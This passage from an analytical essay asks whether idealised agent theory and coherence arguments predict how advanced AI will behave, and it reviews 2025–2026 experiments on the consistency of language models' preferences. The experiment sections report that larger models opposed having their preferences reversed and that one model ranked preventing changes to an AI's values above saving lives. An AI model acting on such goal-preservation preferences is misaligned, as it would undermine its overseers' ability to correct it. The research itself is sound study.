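Leike and Hutter also prove that Pareto optimality is trivial in the class of all computable environments, because every policy meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. To do better than a foolish policy anywhere, a clever policy must act differently from it at some point. But the class includes an environment that leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the foolish policy does and 0 forever to any other. The clever policy does worse in that environment, so the foolish policy is still Pareto optimal.

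This limits any argument that starts from dominated strategies. If an agent must allow for every computable world, avoiding dominated policies rules out no behaviour. The argument works only if someone narrows the range of worlds or says which are more likely, and its conclusion then depends partly on that choice.

Another standard is Legg–Hutter intelligence, which averages a policy's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. The table gives their verdict on the main standards.

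| Standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best possible reward in the true environment | The agent has to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it |
| Highest Legg–Hutter intelligence | It depends on the universal machine |
| Performance that approaches the best possible in every computable environment | No policy can meet it |
| The same, but averaged over time | AIXI fails it, though an agent with extra exploration meets it |

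The agent in the last row has to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can even meet this standard by falling into a trap, since it may then be doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical version of the same criticism. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system starts with a good deal of it, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Like Google's system, a superintelligence that people build will start with knowledge of this world, so AIXI may be a poor guide to how it would act early on.

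### Goals without an upper limit

Hutter's formula assumes that rewards have a maximum. Many common examples of dangerous AI drop this assumption, since an AI that maximises paperclips always prefers one more. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent whose utility is a computable function of its percepts with no upper limit, and which gives every computable world some probability in the way Solomonoff proposed. It shows that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined.

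Suppose, for example, that hypothesis n has probability 1/2ⁿ and predicts 2ⁿ paperclips. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, and there are infinitely many hypotheses, so the expected number is infinite. Making the probabilities shrink faster, at any rate a program could calculate, doesn't help, because short programs can describe worlds with payoffs so large that they outgrow the improbability infinitely often. If utility can also be arbitrarily bad, the sum is undefined, and the agent can't tell whether building a factory is better than doing nothing.

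de Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a utility function with an upper limit. An agent could also care about the world instead of its percepts, have a utility function that no program can compute, or consider fewer hypotheses. An earlier proof, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), establishes that with priors of this kind, computable utility functions give finite expected utilities if and only if they are bounded.

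Real machines store finite numbers, so this theorem won't stall a paperclip factory. But it undermines arguments that rely on "maximise paperclips" as a complete description of an ideal agent. Once utility has an upper limit, the agent's behaviour depends on where the limit is and how gradually utility approaches it. An agent whose utility is close to the limit after a billion paperclips has much less reason to take risks for more.

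Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, so that designers could specify a goal directly instead of using rewards. They then have to decide how the agent should treat programs that fit the data so far but then stop producing percepts. AIXI can't discard these programs, because no algorithm can identify them all. The usual approach treats the end of percepts as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and study an agent that assumes the worst.

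The decision can change what AIXI does. In one of their examples, a safe button gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky button gives 2, but each press has an even chance of stopping the percepts before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so always pressing the safe button is worth 1 in total. If the percepts stopping means death, always pressing the risky button is worth 2/3, and AIXI chooses the safe one. If it means ignorance, the worst reward that could follow is still 1, because no smaller reward exists in this world. The risky button is then worth 4/3, and AIXI chooses it.

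### An agent outside its world

AIXI considers only computable worlds and isn't itself computable, so no world it considers can contain it. It treats actions and percepts as its only connection with the environment. It can predict that its rewards will stop, but it can't represent the cause as damage to the machine doing the predicting. Forecasts that a superintelligence would protect its own hardware therefore have to be based on a different model.

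The same gap appears when there are two such agents. An agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth only if the true state of affairs is among its hypotheses, a condition called having a "grain of truth". Neither agent has a hypothesis that describes the other correctly, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. To keep the true universe among the hypotheses, they use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. These agents can predict one another consistently, even though each prediction depends on the others.

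An agent inside its world can reach a different conclusion from the classical one in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so an agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will defect, even against an exact copy of itself. An agent inside its world can instead treat its choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. If it expects the other player to match its choice with probability p, its expected score is 3p for cooperating and 5 − 4p for defecting. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, which includes the case of an exact copy, where p is 1.

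Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents start out expecting some similarity between themselves and others, because the agents give more weight to simpler universes, and a universe is simpler to describe if its agents are alike. They also argue that their model suits current AI systems, which use a single model to predict both actions and observations.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat a choice as evidence in this way. Two ideal agents with unlimited computing power make opposite choices when each faces an exact copy of itself, so anyone predicting how copies of a superintelligence would treat each other has to say which ideal agent the copies resemble. Assuming that the copies are more intelligent doesn't settle this.

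### Limits that mislead

A series of systems can approach a limit without behaving like the system at the limit. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, and both know this. In the last round, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For any finite number of rounds, perfectly rational players who know when the game ends and know that the other is rational will defect throughout.

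In an infinite game, the players can cooperate throughout. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, and a reward one round later is worth δ times as much as the same reward now. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. Both players defecting for ever is also a stable outcome.

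Modelling a very long game as an infinite one gives the wrong answer for these players, however many rounds it has. The answer depends on whether they know when the game will end. If each round has a 99% chance of leading to another, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and the same promise of retaliation can sustain cooperation.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system we are studying. An idealisation is a different system, real or imagined, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the one we are studying. Norton warns that taking a limit can produce a system with unexpected or even inconsistent properties, and argues that the infinite systems of statistical physics should count only as approximations.

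If we lengthen a cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinite cylinder has the same ratio along any stretch of it, so it is a good idealisation. If we instead stretch a ball of radius 1 in one direction into an ever longer cigar shape, the ratio approaches about 2.36. Around its middle, though, the shape approaches the same infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The limit of the ratios is therefore an accurate approximation for long cigars, but the ratio of the limiting object is not. If we enlarge the ball equally in all directions, the ratio approaches 0 and there is no limiting object, since there is no such thing as an infinitely large ball.

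Thermodynamically reversible processes, which textbooks often describe as infinitely slow, are a similar case. In *Infinite Idealizations* (2012), Norton argues that they are instead approximations of processes that take arbitrarily long but finite times.

Decision problems can lack a sensible limit too. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that never presses the button earns nothing. No policy is best, so "what the ideal agent would do" is undefined, although a limited agent can easily earn 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means roughly that what happens very late can't matter much.

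Selection arguments face the same difficulty. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI programs that design their successors. It proves that as the programs' fitness settles at its highest reachable level, their utility to humanity also settles, provided that average utility varies continuously with fitness and stays within bounds. Without such bounds, rare programs can dominate the average. For example, if one program in n is catastrophic after n generations, and each catastrophe does n² units of harm, the average harm is n units and keeps growing even though nearly all the programs are fine. The theorem has no direct counterpart when fitness has no upper limit.

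An argument from a limiting case is stronger when it includes an error bound for systems that fall short of the limit. Richens and Everitt's theorem, for example, covers agents with a given amount of regret and bounds how inaccurate their causal models can be. Most coherence theorems apply only to agents that satisfy the axioms exactly.

### Getting closer without getting better

Whether moving closer to an ideal helps an agent depends on how it moves closer. Suppose an agent is 60% confident in a statement A and 60% confident that A is false. The two should add up to 100%. The Brier loss measures the agent's inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each degree of confidence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

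| Confidence in A | Confidence in not-A | Sum | Loss if A is true | Loss if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.45 |

Moving from the first row to the third makes the agent more accurate whether or not A is true, and moving halfway brings part of that gain in accuracy. Moving from the first row to the last also brings the sum closer to 1, but it makes the agent far less accurate if A is false.

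The philosopher Julia Staffel and the logician Glauber De Bona showed that approximate coherence can bring some of the benefits of full coherence if an agent reduces its incoherence in the right way. With the Brier loss, the right way is to move in a straight line toward the nearest coherent set of beliefs, which improves accuracy at every step, whatever the truth is.

An agent can gain one benefit of coherence without gaining another. With the beliefs in the first row, the agent is guaranteed to lose 20 cents to a Dutch book like the earlier one about rain. With the beliefs in either the second or the last row, the guaranteed loss is 10 cents. Both changes halve the loss, but only one is sure to improve accuracy. A process that penalises guaranteed losses could therefore produce an agent that is harder to exploit but has less accurate beliefs.

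Economists know a more general form of this problem as the theory of second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an ideal outcome can't be met, it may be better to depart from the others as well. Suppose a factory can make each unit for $2, buyers will pay 10 − Q dollars per unit for Q units, and each unit causes $4 of pollution damage. A monopolist would make 4 units, which is also the best number for society, with benefits exceeding all costs by $8. Perfect competition would raise output to 8 units and reduce this surplus to zero. Competition is part of the textbook ideal, but introducing it without dealing with the pollution makes society worse off.

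An agent's faults can offset each other in the same way. For the 60% coin, the Kelly stake is 20%. A gambler who thinks the chance of winning is 80% would calculate a stake of 60%. If he is also timid and bets only a third of what he calculates, he stakes exactly 20% and his wealth grows by about 2% a bet. If he cures only his timidity, he acts on his beliefs more faithfully, as an ideal agent would, but because those beliefs are still wrong, his long-run growth rate falls to about −8% a bet and he eventually loses nearly everything.

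This weakens the inference that whenever an AI becomes more like an ideal agent in one respect, its results also become more like an ideal agent's. The inference is safer when a process corrects all the faults together, or when the remaining faults are small and don't interact. Grace's account of reform doesn't settle whether either condition will hold, because an AI may notice some of its inconsistencies long before others.

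### What coherence costs to check

An agent has to find an inconsistency before it can correct it, and finding every inconsistency may be beyond any computer. Suppose an agent has degrees of confidence in many statements, such as "it will rain or the match will go ahead", built from n basic claims. Its degrees of confidence are coherent if they follow from some assignment of probabilities to all the combinations of true and false for those claims. There are 2ⁿ combinations, about a billion for 30 claims and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

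Some methods avoid listing every combination, but the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For example, if an agent is certain of every statement on a list, its beliefs are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the best-known problem in the family.

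NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are easy, for example when each fact depends directly on only a few others. Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence will appear coherent to people also still holds, because people can't find the inconsistencies that are too hard for the superintelligence to find. But a system might never act if it always checked everything first.

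### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an ideal that includes this cost. They call an agent bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environments:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U).

Here l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, E is the set of environments, U scores what happens, and V is the expected score. AIXI chooses the best action at each step, and its definition ignores the time this takes to compute. In bounded optimality, the designer chooses the best program, and the time the program spends thinking counts against it because the world changes in the meantime.

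Suppose a machine sorts parcels on a conveyor belt. A quick scan takes one second and is right 80% of the time, while a careful scan takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. Each parcel drops off the belt after either two seconds or five, with equal probability, and the machine can't predict which. The quick scan alone scores 80%. The careful scan alone scores 47.5%, because it finishes for only half the parcels. Running the quick scan first, then replacing its answer if the careful one finishes in time, scores 87.5%. This is the best of the three programs, even though it sometimes acts on an answer that it would have changed with more time.

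Exact bounded optimality is hard to prove for complicated programs, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine. This allows a program to be inefficient by a fixed factor, but excludes one whose inefficiency grows without limit as problems get harder.

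Bounded optimality deals with one part of the transfer problem, since a finite machine has only finitely many programs and one of them must be best. But we can infer less from it about how that program behaves. It might contain inconsistent beliefs, rules of thumb or separate parts that disagree, if removing them would take too much time or memory. Which program is best also depends on the machine and the environments, so a forecaster would need to know both. And training may not find the best program, since the definition doesn't specify how to search for it.

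### "Realism about rationality"

A disagreement about the nature of rationality lies behind these technical results. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, and people in AI safety still dispute what the disagreement is about.

Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact formula, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but biologists can't write a short equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum. Such a realist will find it natural to believe that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do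 no visible harm. Ngo was sceptical of this outlook, though he didn't claim that all these beliefs were false.

Ngo described an argument with a friend who thought that a contradiction in Ngo's moral views would break his thinking if somebody made him vastly more intelligent. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind might still consist of loosely connected parts, as human minds do, and that there might be no single correct way to scale a person up. Their disagreement reverses the transfer premise, because it concerns what a limited mind would become if it were made far more intelligent. The friend bases his expectations of a very intelligent mind on his picture of an ideal one, while Ngo doubts that the ideal is well defined.

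A researcher sympathetic to MIRI's work objected that the work doesn't depend on this kind of realism. Rationality might well be more like fitness, the researcher argued, but the theory of evolution is still valuable, and a comparable theory of agents would be too. The researcher also denied that MIRI's work is mainly about perfect agents. Logical induction, one of its results, describes how a computable reasoner can become more coherent over time, so it is a theory of how limited reasoners improve.

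The most substantial objection to that defence was about precision. People build complicated things out of parts they can trust without looking inside. A programmer who writes "x + y" doesn't think about how the computer adds, and could never finish a search engine if she had to. An imprecise theory can support conclusions one step away, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but not a long chain of inferences, because the errors build up. If the theory of rationality is this imprecise, it may help people think about AI in general but not design a particular system safely. The defender agreed that this was a real disagreement, but answered that a safety argument can avoid the problem by relying on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. The critic replied that those assumptions would still have to hold for the system people actually built.

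In the same exchange, Ngo separated two claims that he had treated as one: that intelligence works in a lawful way that we could understand, and that perfect rationality, the limit of increasing intelligence, is well defined. Ngo noted that Einstein had made progress by imagining extreme speeds, but doubted that Darwin could have done so by imagining a perfectly fit animal, perhaps one that lived for ever and had endless offspring. The concept of fitness makes sense for ordinary animals even if "perfect fitness" is not well defined.

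Separating the two claims is the most useful part of the debate, because each can be true of one ability and false of another. Prediction has a fairly clear limit, and there is a bound on how far Solomonoff's method falls short of it. The limit for action depends on the choice of universal machine, on whether utility has an upper bound and on whether the agent is part of its world. Ideal cases therefore give better support to a forecast that a superintelligence will predict well than to a forecast about what it will do with its predictions.

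Another commenter defended the search for simple laws with a story about two groups of astronomers. One group insists that planets move in circles, because the circle is the simplest shape, while the other insists that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but the commenter expected its approach to succeed after drastic revision. Ngo now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised.

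## Experiments on how consistent language models' preferences and errors are

If something pushes AI systems towards the ideal of a consistent agent, more capable systems should be more consistent than less capable ones. Language models are convenient for testing this because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers. A large experiment in February 2025 seemed to confirm the prediction. In 2026, researchers ran experiments on harder questions and got less clear results.

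### A utility function fitted to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote about an experiment using 500 short descriptions of possible events, from the trivial, such as receiving a kayak, to the momentous, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of descriptions to 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the two options to cancel out any tendency to favour one letter.

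Models don't always repeat their answers, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for noise. The utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a mug has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks the kayak 76% of the time. If the kayak's mean is 3, the model picks it 98% of the time.

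When this works well, one mean and one variance per outcome are enough to predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose preferences were also more transitive. To test transitivity, the researchers picked groups of three outcomes at random and looked for circular preferences. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

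Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This was true even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election result. In 20 small scenarios, the value larger models placed on a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

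Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, which resembles the convergent goal of keeping one's goals unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models resist such changes. Larger models also generally had a stronger dislike of outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, so not every result pointed towards power-seeking.

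The pressure premise predicts the growth in consistency, but these results don't identify any pressure. The experiment didn't use money pumps or penalise models for contradicting themselves. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this comes from training on overlapping text. A model that has learned what people write about asteroids and kayaks could rank them consistently even if its training never punished inconsistency.

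### Indifference and gaps look the same

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete. They acknowledge that an agent could have preferential gaps, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot report one.

Their own example shows the difficulty. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". In support, they found that treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities better at predicting the model's other choices.

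The answers suggest that GPT-4o had no settled preference at $3,000. But a model with a preferential gap between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $8,000 would also take the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, and it would still have to give some answer when offered $3,000. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, improving one option slightly would distinguish a gap from exact indifference. An offer of $3,100 should tip the model towards the money if it is exactly indifferent at $3,000, but if it has a gap, it should keep answering "A" until the offer passes $8,000.

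Noise makes this test harder to run. An indifferent model with noisy preferences would move towards the money only gradually as the offer rose, so researchers would need many repetitions to tell a gradual shift from no shift. The fitted utility function can't show whether the model's preferences have gaps either, because a single utility function can't represent a gap. A few gaps would hardly reduce its accuracy if most pairs were easy to rank.

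A second study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), uses "completeness" in a different sense and scores a model as complete if it answers with one of the labels on the menu. This is a sensible check that the model followed the instructions, but a model with many gaps in its preferences could pass it. Neither study therefore shows whether language models have the kind of gaps that Thornley's shutdown proposal would need.

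### Consistency between close alternatives

Circles are rare partly because randomly chosen outcomes tend to differ widely in utility. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The answers to the three pairwise comparisons then form a circle about 0.05% of the time. If the means are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, they form one about 23% of the time, nearly as often as random answers would. A model can therefore produce few circles on a varied list and still be very inconsistent when comparing similar options.

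*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes a test that includes closer alternatives. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave a ladder of versions for each statement, which might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. People revised the ladders, and another model checked that each version was better than the one below it. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

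The researchers then compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times. They tested 16 model configurations, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. For each ladder and statement, a model passed if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Scores ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

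When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures are therefore contradictions between a model's own choices. For example, a model might pick the excellent generator over the good one, and the good one over a holiday, but pick the holiday over the excellent generator.

The average of 59.5% comes from a strict test, in which a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, a model would pass about 61% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each series of results matched the nearest series that never falls, and the average fit was 0.93 out of 1. Most models clearly respond to improvements, with occasional dips.

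The test is too easy in another respect, because a flat series also passes. A model that answered "A" to every question would choose the ladder's outcome exactly half the time at every step, once the researchers averaged the two orders, and would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 gave notably flat results, and with reasoning on it showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its lead in the ranking may come from responding less to the improvements.

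Ajayi and colleagues found the most inconsistency on religion and personal freedom and the least on the survival of people and other species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. The idea is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it, because only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion and only three concern personal freedom.

Buchanan and Foster looked at much simpler options. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, giving each portfolio's expected return and the standard deviation of that return. One portfolio might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They score a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ as

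V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. With returns written as decimals, the first portfolio scores higher if β is above about 1.67, and the second scores higher if it is below. By varying the portfolios, they could estimate each model's β.

In this setting, the models were almost perfectly consistent. They preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, ranked portfolios transitively and responded smoothly to gradual changes. They did worst with changes that shouldn't matter. Moving a portfolio to a different place on the menu, or adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured one portfolio over another. For example, if adding a third portfolio changed the odds of choosing the first over the second from 3:1 to 2:1, the model would still favour the first. If the odds had started close to even,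 a similar shift could reverse the choice.

This agrees with what Ajayi and colleagues found, though the two studies differ in tone. Models mostly rank options in a stable order and are inconsistent when options are nearly tied. Portfolios also have only two features, both numbers, so a model can apply the same trade-off every time, but it has no such rule for comparing a generator with a holiday.

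### The same choice in a different task

A model might answer consistently within one setting but differently in another. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences remained stable under translation, misspellings, different labels and the insertion of unrelated software logs, but none of these changes gave the model a different task.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The researchers then fitted a separate utility function for each model in each setting.

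The overall order barely changed between settings. The correlation between rankings in two settings averaged 0.96, since models put saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt, in every setting. The finer order was less stable. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two of the five settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death, for deaths in six of seven world regions. It didn't do so for any region in the Reddit, news or neutral settings.

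Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome is worth as much as a given amount of another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio overstates the usual change between settings, because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates, which would differ somewhat through random error alone. The average change between two settings was a factor of 1.55. For the exchange rate between money and human life, which is of more practical interest, the highest value was typically 1.89 times the lowest.

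Random error can't easily explain the changes in preference as a whole. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries was more democratic, had better vibes and so on. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons between settings. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10% of tests, and changing how random the model's answers were in 5%.

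None of this has to violate the axioms, just as Grace's example AI could consistently value a red ball more on Tuesdays. But as in that example, the owner may have a reason to make the model more consistent. A charity that used one model for two jobs could save more lives with the same budget if the model didn't pay almost twice as much per life saved in one job as in the other.

It is also unclear whose preferences are changing. A speechwriter who works for two politicians will rank policies differently in each speech without changing their own mind. Similarly, a model writing a Reddit post may be estimating what the user wants the post to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open, but point out that under either explanation, a safety test in one setting gives limited assurance about another. They add that asking a question with no task attached doesn't reveal a model's underlying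 preferences. Only the Reddit setting gave results that differed more from the rest than this no-task setting did.

### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

A model's consistent answers about what it prefers help forecast what AI will do only if those preferences also influence its actions. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are several paintings, but the experiment still measured what the models said they would choose rather than what they did.

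Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, which predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. The model wrote one version of each piece for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

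The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and the models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when there was no prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

The models were capable of doing better. Their work won 76.8% of the time when the researchers added a plea about how much the competition mattered, and 61.2% of the time when they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". Work written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no prize, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. For the harmful causes, they chose ones that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and did not use the models' own rankings.

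Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't reveal desires that motivate a model as similar preferences might motivate an animal. This is fair for the behaviour they tested, but effort is an unusual thing for a preference to affect. A professional translator may care a lot about which charity receives her fee and still translate equally well for either. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a related study by Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference may therefore guide a model's decisions about the preferred thing without making the model try harder at an unrelated task to get it.

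A paperclip maximiser would write a better essay if it expected the prize to be a paperclip factory. The seven models didn't behave like this, which is an important limit on the argument from consistent answers to dangerous behaviour. However, Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and they acknowledge that other situations might bring out such behaviour.

### Whether consistency grows with capability

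Ajayi and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and consistency. The table gives the share of their tests that several models passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

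The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, but it helped Nemotron and Opus only a little and made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Ajayi and colleagues put more weight on reasoning than on size, which fits their GPT-5.4 results better than their results for other models.

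They also suggest that the pattern could come from how developers make small models. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which might smooth out some of the larger model's inconsistencies. Comparing two such models reveals little about the effect of size alone, because they also differ in how they were made.

The range of models tested probably explains much of the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues, who included models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Models that small have trouble understanding the questions, and a model that misunderstands a question can't answer it consistently. We would therefore expect consistency to rise quickly as models become able to read and compare the options, and then more slowly. Most of the 2026 experiments start above that level. Trhlik and colleagues left out models with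 fewer than about 8 billion parameters because, they argued, coherent preferences don't appear below some minimum level of capability.

Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its task and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. A more capable model's answers may depend on more details of its situation. If so, greater capability could make a model more consistent within each setting but less consistent between settings. Five models are too few to establish this, but because it is possible, a claim that a model is "more coherent" should specify what researchers held fixed.

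These results support a modest version of the pressure premise. Models become fairly consistent as they understand the options better, at least when the options are far apart. The experiments don't show continuing pressure towards a single utility function that also settles close cases and applies in every context.

Developers could supply such a push themselves. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched the target. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their ladders as a training signal. If companies will pay for agents whose choices they can predict, future models may become more consistent without any model having lost money to a money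 pump.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable models fail in the same way each time, as an agent with the wrong goal might, or differently each time, as in an industrial accident. The title refers to an earlier essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had surveyed people's impressions of how coherent various minds are.

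If a model estimates the same number many times, its average squared error has two parts. The bias is the distance between its average answer and the truth, and the variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 100. A small model's answers average 110 with a standard deviation of 5, and a large model's answers average 102 with a standard deviation of 4.

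| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% |
| Large model | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The large model's total error is 84% lower, and its variance is also lower. Its error-incoherence is four times as high because its bias fell much more than its variance.

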